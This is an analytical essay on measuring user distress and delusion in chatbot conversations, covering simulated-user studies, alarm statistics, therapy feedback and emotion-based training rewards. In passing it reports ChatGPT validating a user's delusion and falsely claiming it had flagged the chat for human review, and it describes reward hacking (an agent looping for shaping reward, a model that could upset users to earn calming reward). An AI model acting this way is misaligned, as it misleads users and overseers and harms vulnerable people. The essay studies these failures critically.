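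The rise also depends on whether the researchers matched at-risk users with controls who wrote in similar ways. When they repeated the analysis without matching, the at-risk slopes were −0.001 for GPT-5, +0.014 for Llama-8B and +0.004 for Qwen-8B. Matching should hardly affect these slopes, because it removed only controls and kept all 1,166 at-risk users. The researchers don't explain why the slopes changed so much. The unmatched means were higher, between 0.81 and 0.91, which left less room for scores to rise.

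### Drift toward the source posts

A simulated user that sees the same five posts before every message may keep returning to their subjects. For simulated at-risk users, these posts come from people who often write in the forums that the classifier associates with high scores. The simulated users' language could therefore become more "delusional" even if the AI had no influence.

Simulated users could produce figures close to the study's results even if the AI's replies had no effect. Suppose every simulated user starts with a score of 0.5, and each later message moves the score a tenth of the remaining distance toward the typical score of the user's source posts. If that typical score is 0.95 for at-risk users and 0.25 for controls, then over 17 messages the at-risk users average 0.73 with a slope of +0.022, and the controls average 0.37 with a slope of −0.012.

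In the study's own checks, simulated users stayed close to their sources. Their word use correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with posts by the person they were based on, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for a random person's posts. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real people talking to the same models. The simulated users repeated details from their persona descriptions much more, scoring 3.62 out of 10 for this habit, compared with 1.36 for the real people.

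Simulated users can also drift from their instructions. Leins and colleagues cite evidence that language models depart substantially from assigned roles within eight rounds of conversation. The direction of the drift depends on the simulator. In *PSI-Bench* (2026), simulated patients with depression stopped dwelling on their problems by about the third turn, and positive messages increased rapidly by the fourth. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still describing their problems. A developer who tested an assistant on these simulated patients could credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

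Researchers could measure the drift in the DelusionScore study by replacing the AI's replies with neutral prompts such as "Tell me more", or with replies taken from other conversations. Any slope that remained would come mainly from the simulated user.

### Topic or delusion?

On posts held back from training, the classifier identified the kind of forum a post came from with a balanced accuracy of 93%. When two people judged whether 100 posts were delusional, their verdicts matched the kind of forum only 80% of the time. The classifier must therefore use more than what human readers consider delusional, probably including the topic. For example, many people with depersonalization know that the world is real and are distressed that it doesn't feel that way, but a post about this would still count as delusion-related in the training data.

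In the sample conversations, the control user's scores fall when the subject changes. The first four messages, about a big payday, average 0.45, and the next 13, mostly about pricing plans and sales, average 0.16. This user had no delusion to recover from, but the change of subject gives a slope as negative as the controls' average. The control's opening, "He got himself a fat paycheck", scores 0.45, slightly more than the at-risk user's opening about imagining a different life (0.42). The researchers paraphrased the printed messages, so the scores may be for slightly different wording.

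The slopes within individual themes also suggest an effect of topic. The researchers sorted the language into 11 themes, such as surveillance and astrology, and measured the slope in each. For all three models, the overall slope is higher than the slope in any theme. For GPT-5, the overall slope is 0.021, while the theme slopes range from 0.006 to 0.013. This could happen if simulated users moved from low-scoring themes to high-scoring ones as they talked.

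Topic can't fully explain the scores, though the researchers acknowledge that they may partly reflect it. Two of the researchers rated 100 conversation turns for delusion, and the classifier agreed with them on 76% after they converted its scores into categories. A useful test would simulate users who discuss the same themes without believing them, such as a novelist writing about surveillance or a philosophy student asking whether reality is a simulation. If their scores also rose, a developer couldn't use the slope to measure belief.

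### What the reversal adds

Drift and topic preference can't easily explain why the slopes reversed when the AI was given the score, because the simulated users still had the same source posts. In one pair of sample conversations, an at-risk user begins with the same message about a life elsewhere that feels more real, then describes a café. The ordinary AI treats the café as a calling and a memory, and the user's score ends at 0.90. The AI that is given the score explains that repeated thoughts can come to feel like memories, and the user's score ends at 0.21.

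With GPT-5, the two conditions differ by 0.04 per user message, or about 0.64 over the conversation. Two people also read 100 conversations and judged whether delusional language was decreasing. Their answers matched the condition 88% of the time, so the reversal isn't just an artifact of the classifier. I think this is the study's strongest evidence that the AI's replies affect users, at least simulated ones.

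It is unclear how much the score itself helped. The added instruction was to respond according to a "delusion score", and that wording may have made the AI more cautious whatever the score was. Giving the AI random scores would test this.

Simulated users may also be easier to influence than people. In *PRISM-X*, they scored 3.41 out of 10 for agreeing with and validating the assistant, compared with 1.18 for real users. They may agree just as readily whether the assistant encourages an idea or plays it down. Effects found in simulated users may go in the same direction in people, even if their size differs.

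### SIM-VAIL and the chatbot's side of the conversation

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test that tracks the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's state. The test combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking approval for something risky, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude was instructed to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a safety failure.

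An automatic rater scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. The scores rose as conversations went on, fastest with users simulating mania and psychosis. A clustering method sorted the conversations into four types: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery. The types overlap considerably. Their average silhouette width, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.32.

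The rising scores partly reflect the simulated user's pressure on the chatbot. When Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote a user message to be calmer and regenerated the chatbot's next reply, the new reply was much less concerning.

The researchers also tested the reverse influence by replaying conversations from the first reply that scored 7 or more. One branch kept this reply, and the other replaced it with a safer version. Over the next five exchanges, replies in the safer branch scored 0.41 points lower on average. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because both branches started from the same extreme point. Developers could use the same design to measure user states by scoring the simulated user's messages in each branch.

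Agreement between raters was much lower for single exchanges than for whole conversations.

| Who rated | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians | One exchange | Correlation of 0.41 |
| A clinician and the automatic rater | One exchange | Correlation of 0.49 |
| One psychiatrist and the automatic rater | Whole conversation | Intraclass correlation of 0.73 |
| Two automatic raters | Whole conversation | Correlation of 0.91 |

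The rows aren't fully comparable. The psychiatrist was one of the researchers who developed the test, and two automatic raters can agree because they make the same mistakes. Still, a whole conversation gives raters much more to judge than one exchange. If the chatbot behaved the same way throughout, averaging each clinician's ratings over eight exchanges could raise the agreement between clinicians from 0.41 to about 0.85. But then there would be no change to measure. Finding the moment when a conversation went wrong still depends on ratings of single exchanges.

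The correlation of 0.49 partly reflects errors in the clinicians' ratings. Dividing it by the square root of 0.41 gives 0.77, a rough estimate of how closely the automatic rater follows the opinion that clinicians share. That is respectable for rating a single reply, but the difference between two replies' ratings would be less reliable.

### Conversations that stop at the worst moment

In SIM-VAIL, the simulated user could end the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed, which is a form of state-dependent stopping. To compare trajectories, Weilnhammer and colleagues filled in the missing exchanges with the last observed score, which can create an escalation in the data.

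Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a one-in-five chance of scoring 8, which counts as a failure, and otherwise scores 2. Each conversation stops at the first 8 or after ten exchanges. The average score at the first exchange is 3.2. If a conversation that stops early has its last score repeated for the remaining exchanges, the average at the tenth exchange is 7.4, although the chatbot never became more likely to fail.

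To test whether the stopping rule had created the escalation, Weilnhammer and colleagues took 766 conversations that had stopped early and continued them to ten exchanges. The average score for a whole conversation rose by 0.23 points, and 83.5% of the conversations kept their original type. If the failures had been isolated accidents, many conversations would have returned to low scores and changed type. The stopping rule therefore probably did not create most of the escalation.

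*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) also lets simulated users end conversations, because its researchers consider this necessary for a faithful simulation. It reports trajectories for a fixed group of conversations, so the averages don't change just because some conversations have ended. Researchers who want both realism and an unbiased slope could run each simulation twice, once letting the simulated user decide when to stop and once with a fixed length.

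### How synthetic counselling differs from human counselling

The clinicians in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the simulated exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine. But a message can be plausible on its own even if the user's feelings change unrealistically over the conversation.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* by comparing ten sets of counselling dialogues. Their human reference is ESConv, 1,300 chats in which trained crowdworkers supported people with personal problems. The researchers scored distress from 0 to 1, much as they did in their study of Crisis Text Line.

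Many synthetic dialogues end plausibly, but in all eight fully synthetic sets the distress curve has a different shape than in ESConv. To test whether better instructions would help, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write both sides of 200 conversations, half with the original prompt and half with one revised to improve this measure.

| Measure | Human | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
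| Conversations that end positively | 67.3% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| Point at which recovery begins (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Average change in distress after a counsellor's message | −0.041 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Information from the counsellor's strategy (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Information from the counsellor's emotion (bits) | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The last two rows show how much the counsellor's message helps predict the patient's next distress level, after accounting for the current level and the stage of the conversation. Better instructions made the overall course more human but barely changed how patients responded from turn to turn. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. None closed even 15% of the gap in the last three measures.

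Part of the difference in how much distress falls per message comes from conversation length. A human chat has about 15 counsellor messages, so distress falls by roughly 0.6 in total. The prompt for the synthetic chats specified 60 to 80 messages, about 35 of them from the counsellor, which gives a total fall of about 0.3. The synthetic patients therefore improved about half as much over a whole conversation, although the per-message figures differ by a factor of more than four.

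ESConv also covers only one kind of human conversation, and its supporters were peers rather than professional counsellors. In ESConv, the supporter's strategy explained only 1.9% of the variation in how distress changed from one help-seeker message to the next. A developer who wants to learn which replies help would therefore need many human conversations, and synthetic ones may not contain this relationship at all.

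Signals that a developer tunes on simulations can behave differently with people. In one synthetic set, where two models played the patient and the counsellor, the patient's sentiment changed category between neighbouring messages 6.4% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the human patients in ESConv. A signal that treated any such change as unusual would be triggered about six times as often by the human patients. Simulated patients can also change sentiment more often than human ones, as in another synthetic set where the rate was 50.8%.

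These patients' weak responses seem to conflict with the agreeable users in *PRISM-X* and the strong reversal in the DelusionScore study, but the simulations differ in important ways. Gong and colleagues often had one model write both sides, and told patients to be sceptical of suggestions. A simulated user may also follow the general tone of a conversation without reacting realistically to each message. Developers therefore can't assume that simulations consistently exaggerate or understate the AI's influence.

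### Planting a change of known size

In a simulation, a developer can set how much the user's distress changes over the conversation, then test whether the measure recovers that change.

A persona description isn't enough to control how a simulated user's emotional state changes. In pilot studies for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), some simulated users with only a persona became hostile immediately, and others stayed emotionally flat. The researchers added a pacing function that sets the emotional intensity of each turn. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) assigned distress levels to simulated users. To check the result, two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated single messages for distress and delusional content without seeing the rest of the conversation. This check is essential because a message written to express severe distress may not seem severe to a reader.

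Suppose a developer simulates 100 conversations in which the user's score falls by 3 points, 100 in which it stays the same and 100 in which it rises by 3 points, and human readers confirm the levels. The rater reports average changes of −1.9, −0.4 and +1.1. These averages span 3 points instead of 6, so the rater records only half of the simulated difference. It also reports an improvement (a fall of 0.4 points) when nothing changed. If the errors in individual change scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average has a standard error of 0.15, so the false improvement is unlikely to be chance.

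The developer should report these errors in points as well as reporting reliability, because reliability also depends on how much the true changes vary. The planted changes have a variance of 6, which the rater's compression reduces to 1.5. With an error variance of 2.25, the reliability in the test is 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 2.25) = 0.40. If real users' true changes have a variance of only 1, the same rater has a reliability of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.10.

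It's just as useful to simulate changes that shouldn't affect the measure. A simulated user could move from describing a problem to asking for practical help, or write shorter and shorter messages, while staying equally distressed. Any change in the distress score would be a measurement error.

Fixed scripts give even more control. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one per day, to 15 models. The messages portray a man who moves from stress and worries about privacy to psychotic ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 first described his experiences in clinical terms on day 5 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four models never did. Because the messages stayed the same whatever the models replied, these differences can't come from the user, but the study also can't show how the replies would have affected him.

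A developer could also use such a script to test a rater that reads the whole conversation. The user's words are identical in all 15 versions, so his distress scores should be nearly identical too. If the scores were lower after reassuring replies, the rater would be scoring the AI's tone as if it were the user's.

*EmoHarbor* (2026) describes a simulated user in which one part records a private emotional state after each AI reply and another part writes the message that the AI sees. Researchers could test the gap between state and expression by comparing a rater's scores with the private record. But a language model writes both the record and the messages, and the messages may reveal the recorded state more openly than a person's would. The rater should also come from a different model family than the simulated user, because models from the same family may agree too easily.

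A measure that can't detect a 3-point change built into a simulated user's clearly written messages is unlikely to detect one in real messages. Measures that succeed must still pass the same test on real people, who may hide their distress, joke about it or stop replying.

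## Change signals as alarms for human review

A measure that detects changes planted in simulated conversations can still make a poor alarm on a real platform. Developers choose how many simulated conversations get worse, but few real ones do, so even a measure that rarely errs can produce mostly false alarms.

### The arithmetic of one alarm

Suppose a developer compares each user's distress score on the first and last turns, and sends the conversation to a human reviewer if the score rose by more than 2.77 points, the general assistant's threshold for reliable change. Suppose also that true distress rises by about 4 points in 1 conversation in 1,000 and stays the same in the rest. The alarm then catches 80% of the conversations where distress truly rose and wrongly flags 2.5% of the others.

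| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly deteriorated | 100 | 80 |
| Did not deteriorate | 99,900 | 2,498 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,578 |

Only 80 of the 2,578 flags (about 3%) are right, mainly because the base rate, the share of conversations that truly deteriorate, is low. On a crisis line where 1 in 10 conversations deteriorated, 78% of the same alarm's flags would be right.

Raising the threshold to about 4.5 points would cut the false alarms from 2,498 to 80. But the alarm would then catch only 36 of the 100 deteriorations, and more than two thirds of its flags would still be wrong. Halving the rater's error would help much more. The original threshold would then catch about 95 deteriorations with only four or five false alarms. That calculation assumes the errors are normally distributed, though, and a rater that misreads a joke about dying can be wrong by far more than a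 normal distribution would predict.

Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. If they confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the wrong ones, 72 correct and 125 wrong flags remain, so 37% of the confirmed flags are right. At five minutes per flagged conversation, the review takes about 215 hours for every 100,000 conversations. Reviewers see the same words as the rater, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

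Whether 3% or 37% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but telling a relative that someone may be suicidal could do a lot of harm.

### Checking after every message

Checking only after the last message is too late to help during the conversation, so a developer will want to check after every message. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a user sends 21 messages without any change in distress, and the developer compares each of the last 20 with the first, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21%. (It would be 40% if the comparisons were independent, but they all use the same baseline, so false alarms are concentrated in conversations whose first score happened to be too low.) Even if this alarm caught every deterioration, fewer than 1 flag in 200 would be correct.

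Raising the threshold to about 4.1 points brings the false-alarm rate for the whole conversation back to 2.5%. At that threshold, a user whose distress truly rises by 4 points has slightly less than a 50% chance of triggering the alarm at any one check.

Sequential methods make better use of repeated scores. The best known is the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It adds up how far each score lies above the user's usual level, after subtracting a small allowance for noise:

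new sum = old sum + (score − usual level − 0.5), or 0 if the result is negative

With a rater error of 1 point, a common choice is to raise the alarm when the sum passes 5. Suppose a user's usual level is 4 and the next five scores are 5, 6, 5, 7 and 6. The sums after each message are 0.5, 2, 2.5, 5 and 6.5, so the alarm goes off at the fifth message, although no single score was more than 3 points above the usual level.

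The table compares this with an alarm that goes off whenever a single score is more than 3.07 points above the usual level. I chose that limit so that both give about one false alarm per 930 messages, which means a false alarm in about 2% of 20-message conversations.

| True rise in distress | Average messages until alarm: single score | Average messages until alarm: cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
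| 1 point | 52 | 10 |
| 2 points | 7 | 4 |
| 4 points | 1.2 | 2 |

The cumulative sum detects small, lasting rises far sooner than the single-score alarm, but it still needs ten messages, which is longer than many conversations. It is slower than the single-score alarm to detect a sudden large rise.

Both alarms also require the user's usual level, which a developer seldom knows. If the developer estimates it from a first message that scored 1 point too low, the sums grow as they would after a real 1-point rise and trigger a false alarm after about ten messages. Earlier conversations give a steadier estimate, but people often open a chat because they are upset, so a user's score may be well above their usual level from the first message.

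### Whether change adds anything to the current score

A user who scores 9 in every message has a slope of zero, so they never trigger an alarm based on change. A user who goes from 0 to 3 triggers it, although they may only have moved from cheerful small talk to an ordinary complaint. Developers therefore need to know whether change and the current score together predict a later outcome better than the current score alone.

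It can even count in the opposite direction. For the general assistant, 2.5 of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between users, 1.5 from passing moods and 1 from rater error. Suppose the average score is 5, a user's mood at the end is unrelated to their mood at the start, and the outcome is how distressed the user is a week later, when both moods have passed. The best prediction is then

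predicted distress = 1.67 + ⅔ × current score − ⅓ × change score

The prediction is 5.7 for a user who rose from 4 to 8, and 7 for a user who started at 8 and stayed there. An alarm based on change would flag the first user and ignore the second, who is likely to be worse off. If deterioration tends to cause further deterioration, as it might in a delusional spiral, the weight on change could be positive instead. Only data on later outcomes can show whether the weight is negative or positive.

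To run the test, a developer could record, for every user who reaches a tenth message, the score at that point and the slope up to then. The outcome should come from a source other than the rater, such as a survey the next day, because a rater that misreads someone today will probably misread them tomorrow. The developer then fits one model that predicts the outcome from the current score and another that adds the slope, and compares them on new users. For an alarm, the most useful comparison is how many of the users who later did badly were among, say, the 1% each model ranked most at risk.

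The slope can pass this test just by adding information about the user's lasting level. In the example above, the change score helps only because it brings in the first score as a second measurement of that level. The average of the two scores predicts the outcome just as well, and change adds nothing to a model that includes that average. A fair test should therefore compare the slope with the average of several scores as well as with the latest one.

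### Alarms in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists have used alarms based on change since the early 2000s. In the best-known system, patients fill in the Outcome Questionnaire-45 before each session, answering 45 questions about the past week. Total scores range from 0 to 180, and a change of at least 14 points counts as reliable.

Lambert's *Presidential address* (2007) explains how the system decides that a patient is "not on track". Researchers divided 11,492 patients into 50 groups by their starting score and modelled how scores in each group usually changed from session to session. The therapist gets a red warning if a patient's score is among roughly the worst 10% for people who started at the same level, and a yellow warning if it is only among the worst 15%.

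These recovery curves solve two of the problems with raw change. Very high starting scores usually fall toward the mean, and the curve for those patients already includes that fall. A severely distressed patient can therefore trigger a warning even if their score stays flat.

Therapists need help identifying clients who will get worse. In *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015), Lambert, a partner in the company that sells the system, describes a study that compared 40 therapists' predictions with the algorithm's. The therapists knew that about 8% of clients would probably end treatment worse than they began. Of 550 clients, they named three who would deteriorate and were right about one. Forty deteriorated, and the algorithm had flagged 36 of them. But that 90% catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, because flagging nine in ten clients at random would catch about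 as many.

*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) gives enough detail to calculate both. The alarm compared each patient's scores on a depression questionnaire and an anxiety questionnaire with those of earlier patients who had started at the same level. It went off when either score passed the upper limit of an 80% prediction interval, a limit that about 10% of patients should exceed at any one session. The researchers also applied this rule to the control group, but that group's therapists never saw the warnings.

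In *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, Lucock, Halstead and colleagues (2015) checked patients only once, at session 4, and flagged those whose score on a ten-question measure had worsened by at least 5 points.

| Alarm | Patients flagged | Deteriorations caught | Flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session, no feedback to therapists (Delgadillo and colleagues) | 610 of 1,057 (58%) | 68 of 76 (89%) | 11% |
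| Session 4 only, with feedback (Lucock and colleagues) | 26 of 202 (13%) | 9 of 17 (53%) | 35% |
| Session 4 only, no feedback (Lucock and colleagues) | 12 of 136 (9%) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 25% |

The studies used different questionnaires and thresholds, and the numbers in the last two rows are small. Still, they show that repeated checking flags more patients, as expected. A limit that 10% of patients should cross at one session flagged 58% of them over an average of six sessions and two questionnaires.

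The flags had some use even when a patient didn't deteriorate, because flagged patients were less likely to improve. In the control group of Delgadillo and colleagues, 52% of flagged patients improved reliably, compared with 70% of the others. The catch rate of 89% probably overstates how well the alarm works, since the count may include warnings at the final session, where the score that triggers the alarm is also the outcome. The trial also doesn't show whether the recovery curves predict deterioration better than the current score alone.

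If 1 in 1,000 conversations on a chat platform deteriorated, an alarm with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would be correct in only about 1 of every 600 flags.

### What the alarms achieved

An alarm that is usually wrong can still help if responding to it takes little effort. Delgadillo and colleagues randomly assigned 77 therapists in eight English health service organisations to work with or without the warnings. They treated 2,233 patients. The therapists who saw the warnings had a day of training and agreed to discuss each warning with the patient and with a supervisor.

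Among flagged patients, those whose therapists saw the warnings ended treatment about 1 point lower on the 27-point depression scale, an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect on anxiety was 0.19 standard deviations. In the feedback group, 6.5% of flagged patients deteriorated reliably, compared with 11.1% in the control group. That is about one fewer patient deteriorating for every 22 flagged. The warnings made no clear difference to how many patients improved reliably. The training may also have contributed, because the control therapists didn't receive it.

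Results across the field are similar. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.17 for patients who were not on track. At 0.15, the average patient with feedback does better than about 56% of patients without it.

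*Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews meta-analyses of progress feedback, which estimate effect sizes from 0.17 to 0.53 for patients not on track. The effects tend to be larger when therapists also get tools for working out what has gone wrong. Some studies of severely ill patients found no benefit or possible harm, and a warning without guidance may demoralise therapists. The review also notes that most studies use the same questionnaire for the warnings and the outcome, and patients who discuss their score every week may learn to report a better one.

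A chat platform lacks much of what makes these alarms work. The Outcome Questionnaire asks the same 45 questions each time and has a retest reliability of 0.84 over three weeks, whereas a score for one chat turn may rest on ten words about whatever the user mentioned. Patients answer at scheduled sessions, but chat users stop when they like, so a recovery curve for the twentieth message would describe only the people still writing. About 7% of the control patients in the English trial deteriorated, which is 70 times the rate in the chat example.

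A therapist can also respond to a false alarm by asking the patient about it and carrying on, but a platform's reviewer is reading the transcript of someone they don't know. A developer might more easily respond by adjusting the AI's replies, as the DelusionScore study did with simulated users. But a group average would be enough to test that adjustment, so no one would need to decide which users were in danger.

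### Measuring the AI's behaviour instead

Researchers at Microsoft argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) that developers should stop trying to detect harm from logs, because harm depends on a user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations, and logs contain too little information to show it. The AI's replies are fully visible and are the part of the conversation that a developer can change. The researchers therefore chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm and that a rater can recognise in a single reply.

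| Behaviour | What counts |
|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | The AI asserts that it is conscious or wants to go on existing |
| Claiming human experience | It presents a childhood, family or past events as its own |
| Claiming physical embodiment | It claims a body, a physical location or senses |
| Claiming emotions | It claims real feelings, beyond ordinary politeness |
| Attachment reinforcement | It asks the user to stay or come back for its own sake |
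| Human-replacement encouragement | It presents itself as better than human relationships, or a substitute for them |
| Unconditional-agreement promise | It promises to back the user whatever the evidence |
| Privacy-violation encouragement | It helps the user spy on someone or expose their private information |

In their best detector, a simple classifier picks out suspicious replies, and a large language model then confirms or rejects each one. On replies labelled by a person, 86% of the detector's flags were right (precision) and it found 76% of the cases (recall), averaged over the eight behaviours.

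Precision depends on the base rate for behaviours, as it does for distress. Akpinar and colleagues chose test replies where the behaviours were common, and one person labelled them, so 0.86 is a poor guide to precision in ordinary traffic. They also ran the detector on about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot conversations. It flagged 1.5% of replies, while the language model on its own flagged 0.4%. This is hard to explain, because the detector should flag only what the language model confirms.

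To see whether the behaviours form patterns over a conversation, Akpinar and colleagues applied the detector to 6,237 replies from DelusionEval, which contains conversations from the people whose reports of harm Moore and colleagues received. After a reply that claimed emotions, the next reply was 3.6 times as likely as the average reply to claim them too. For replies that reinforced attachment, the ratio was 7.3. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

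The researchers take this clustering as support for tracking the behaviours over time, but it doesn't show that one such reply leads to another. Suppose a tenth of conversations contain a behaviour in a random half of their replies and the rest never contain it. The overall rate is 5%, but after one detection the chance of another in the next reply is 50%, ten times as high, even though nothing escalates in any of these conversations. Akpinar and colleagues could test whether the behaviour builds up by shuffling the replies within each conversation and checking whether the clustering weakens.

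The main objection to their proposal is that the AI's behaviour doesn't reveal who is being harmed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, and who later died. A person can write such messages to an assistant that shows none of the eight behaviours, in which case only the user's words contain the warning. The list also leaves out confirming a user's false beliefs, which matters a great deal for delusions. An AI can tell a user he really is a prophet without claiming feelings or promising to agree with him in future.

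Akpinar and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe their list as incomplete, say that researchers still need to link the behaviours to users' outcomes, and warn against using the flags to judge individual users. Their detector is therefore better suited to finding faults in a model than people in danger. An explicit statement of suicidal intent is probably a more useful sign of danger than any slope, and a developer can act on it the first time it appears.

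### What companies disclose

OpenAI has published the most about detecting risk over long conversations. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

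In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them when a later request would look harmless on its own. The notes record facts from earlier messages, not a trend in the user's state. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI found that safe replies improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

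These percentages describe ChatGPT's replies and don't measure how often the system misses a person at risk or wrongly flags someone who isn't. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI compares its detector to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't say how many false positives. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI aims to complete the human review within an hour, but the announcement gives no error rates either.

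Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and shows the user a banner with sources of human support. Since the banner goes only to the user, a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn test conversations, but gives no error rates for the classifier.

Detection also helps only if someone responds. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, a user who believed he had to save the world. ChatGPT had encouraged this belief for nearly a month. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages from this period. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it told him it had marked the conversation for human review, which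 it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team and received generic replies.

With little extra work, companies could publish the share of flags that their reviewers confirm, since the reviewers already make these decisions. The share of cases that an alarm misses is harder to estimate. In the example with 100,000 conversations, the alarm misses 20 deteriorations among about 97,400 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 of these would contain only about two. A company could find more of them by sampling most heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It would still need to include a few conversations with the lowest scores, where the rater may have missed the distress entirely.

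## Change signals as rewards in training

Training a model on changes in users' states doesn't require deciding which users are in danger, so an error about one person matters less than it does for an alarm that flags users at risk. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different replies, a rater gives each result a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The model therefore gets better at producing whatever the rater counts as improvement, even where the rater is wrong.

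### Three systems that reward users' emotions

EmoLLM's reward combines a change score with scores for factual reliability, sound reasoning and plausible predictions of the user's reaction. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in conversations of up to eight turns with a user played by GPT-5-mini. On scenarios from a collection of emotional conversations, the trained model's users ended at an average of 4.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.58 for the original model. Factual accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.3%. The test conversations stop as soon as an evaluator considers the user's feelings resolved, which raises every model's final scores.

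Zhang and colleagues tested versions of EmoLLM without several other components, but none that lacked only the change reward, so the effect of that reward alone is unclear. They also did not measure any real user's state. In a blinded check of 100 scenarios, reviewers ranked EmoLLM's conversations above those of two simpler versions, but the reviewers were judging transcripts, not reporting their own feelings.

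*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model with a simulated user's emotion score at the end of a conversation, divided by 100. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice. After every reply, the language model playing the user estimates how the reply felt and raises or lowers the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points. Training raised a small model's score on a benchmark of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, and its mathematics score barely changed, from 77.8 to 76.6.

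The users in the benchmark are simulated too, and by default the same model, DeepSeek-V3, plays them in training and testing. The result therefore shows that the trained model learned to satisfy this simulated user. Wang and colleagues point out that the emotion score correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. This is useful evidence, but the correlation could weaken once a model trains on the score, because training also rewards replies that raise the score without being more empathic.

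The third system, LUSTER, from *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), helps users with tasks such as making a booking. It writes several replies to the same point in a conversation, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion scored as +1, 0 or −1. The reward, called the emotion advantage, is a reply's score minus the average score of the alternatives, divided by their standard deviation. LUSTER also earns a reward for completing the task. It completed 58.0% of simulated tasks with an average user sentiment of 0.352, compared with 54.4% and 0.327 for a version without emotion modelling or reinforcement learning.

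Feng and colleagues also paid real people to use the systems and rate their own sentiment afterward. The ratings were 4.22 out of 5 after using LUSTER and 4.05 after using the simpler version. Participants gave only one rating, after the conversation, so the study didn't measure change. LUSTER was also trained on task success, which may have pleased its users more than the emotion reward did.

### What subtraction does to a reward

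Turn-to-turn changes add up to the change score, so rewarding every one of them is the same as rewarding the change score. If the starting score is fixed, the model can influence only the last score. RLVER's reward is therefore equivalent to a change reward for any given starting score, even though it doesn't subtract the starting score.

The two rewards are the same only if falls in mood subtract as much as equal rises add. The woman who was dreading the meeting with her manager had distress scores of 6, 8, 7, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 5. A reward for the total change gives 1 point, while a reward that counts only the improvements gives 5. With the second reward, a model could get more points by upsetting her again and then calming her down.

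This problem is older than language models. Researchers often speed up learning through reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress to the reward for the real goal. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for moving toward its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known bugs of reward shaping to rewards that are not based on a potential, a number assigned to each state. If the added reward is the change in potential from one state to the next, a loop adds no reward overall, because the agent loses as much by moving away as it gains by coming back. They proved that adding rewards of this kind doesn't change which behaviour is best.

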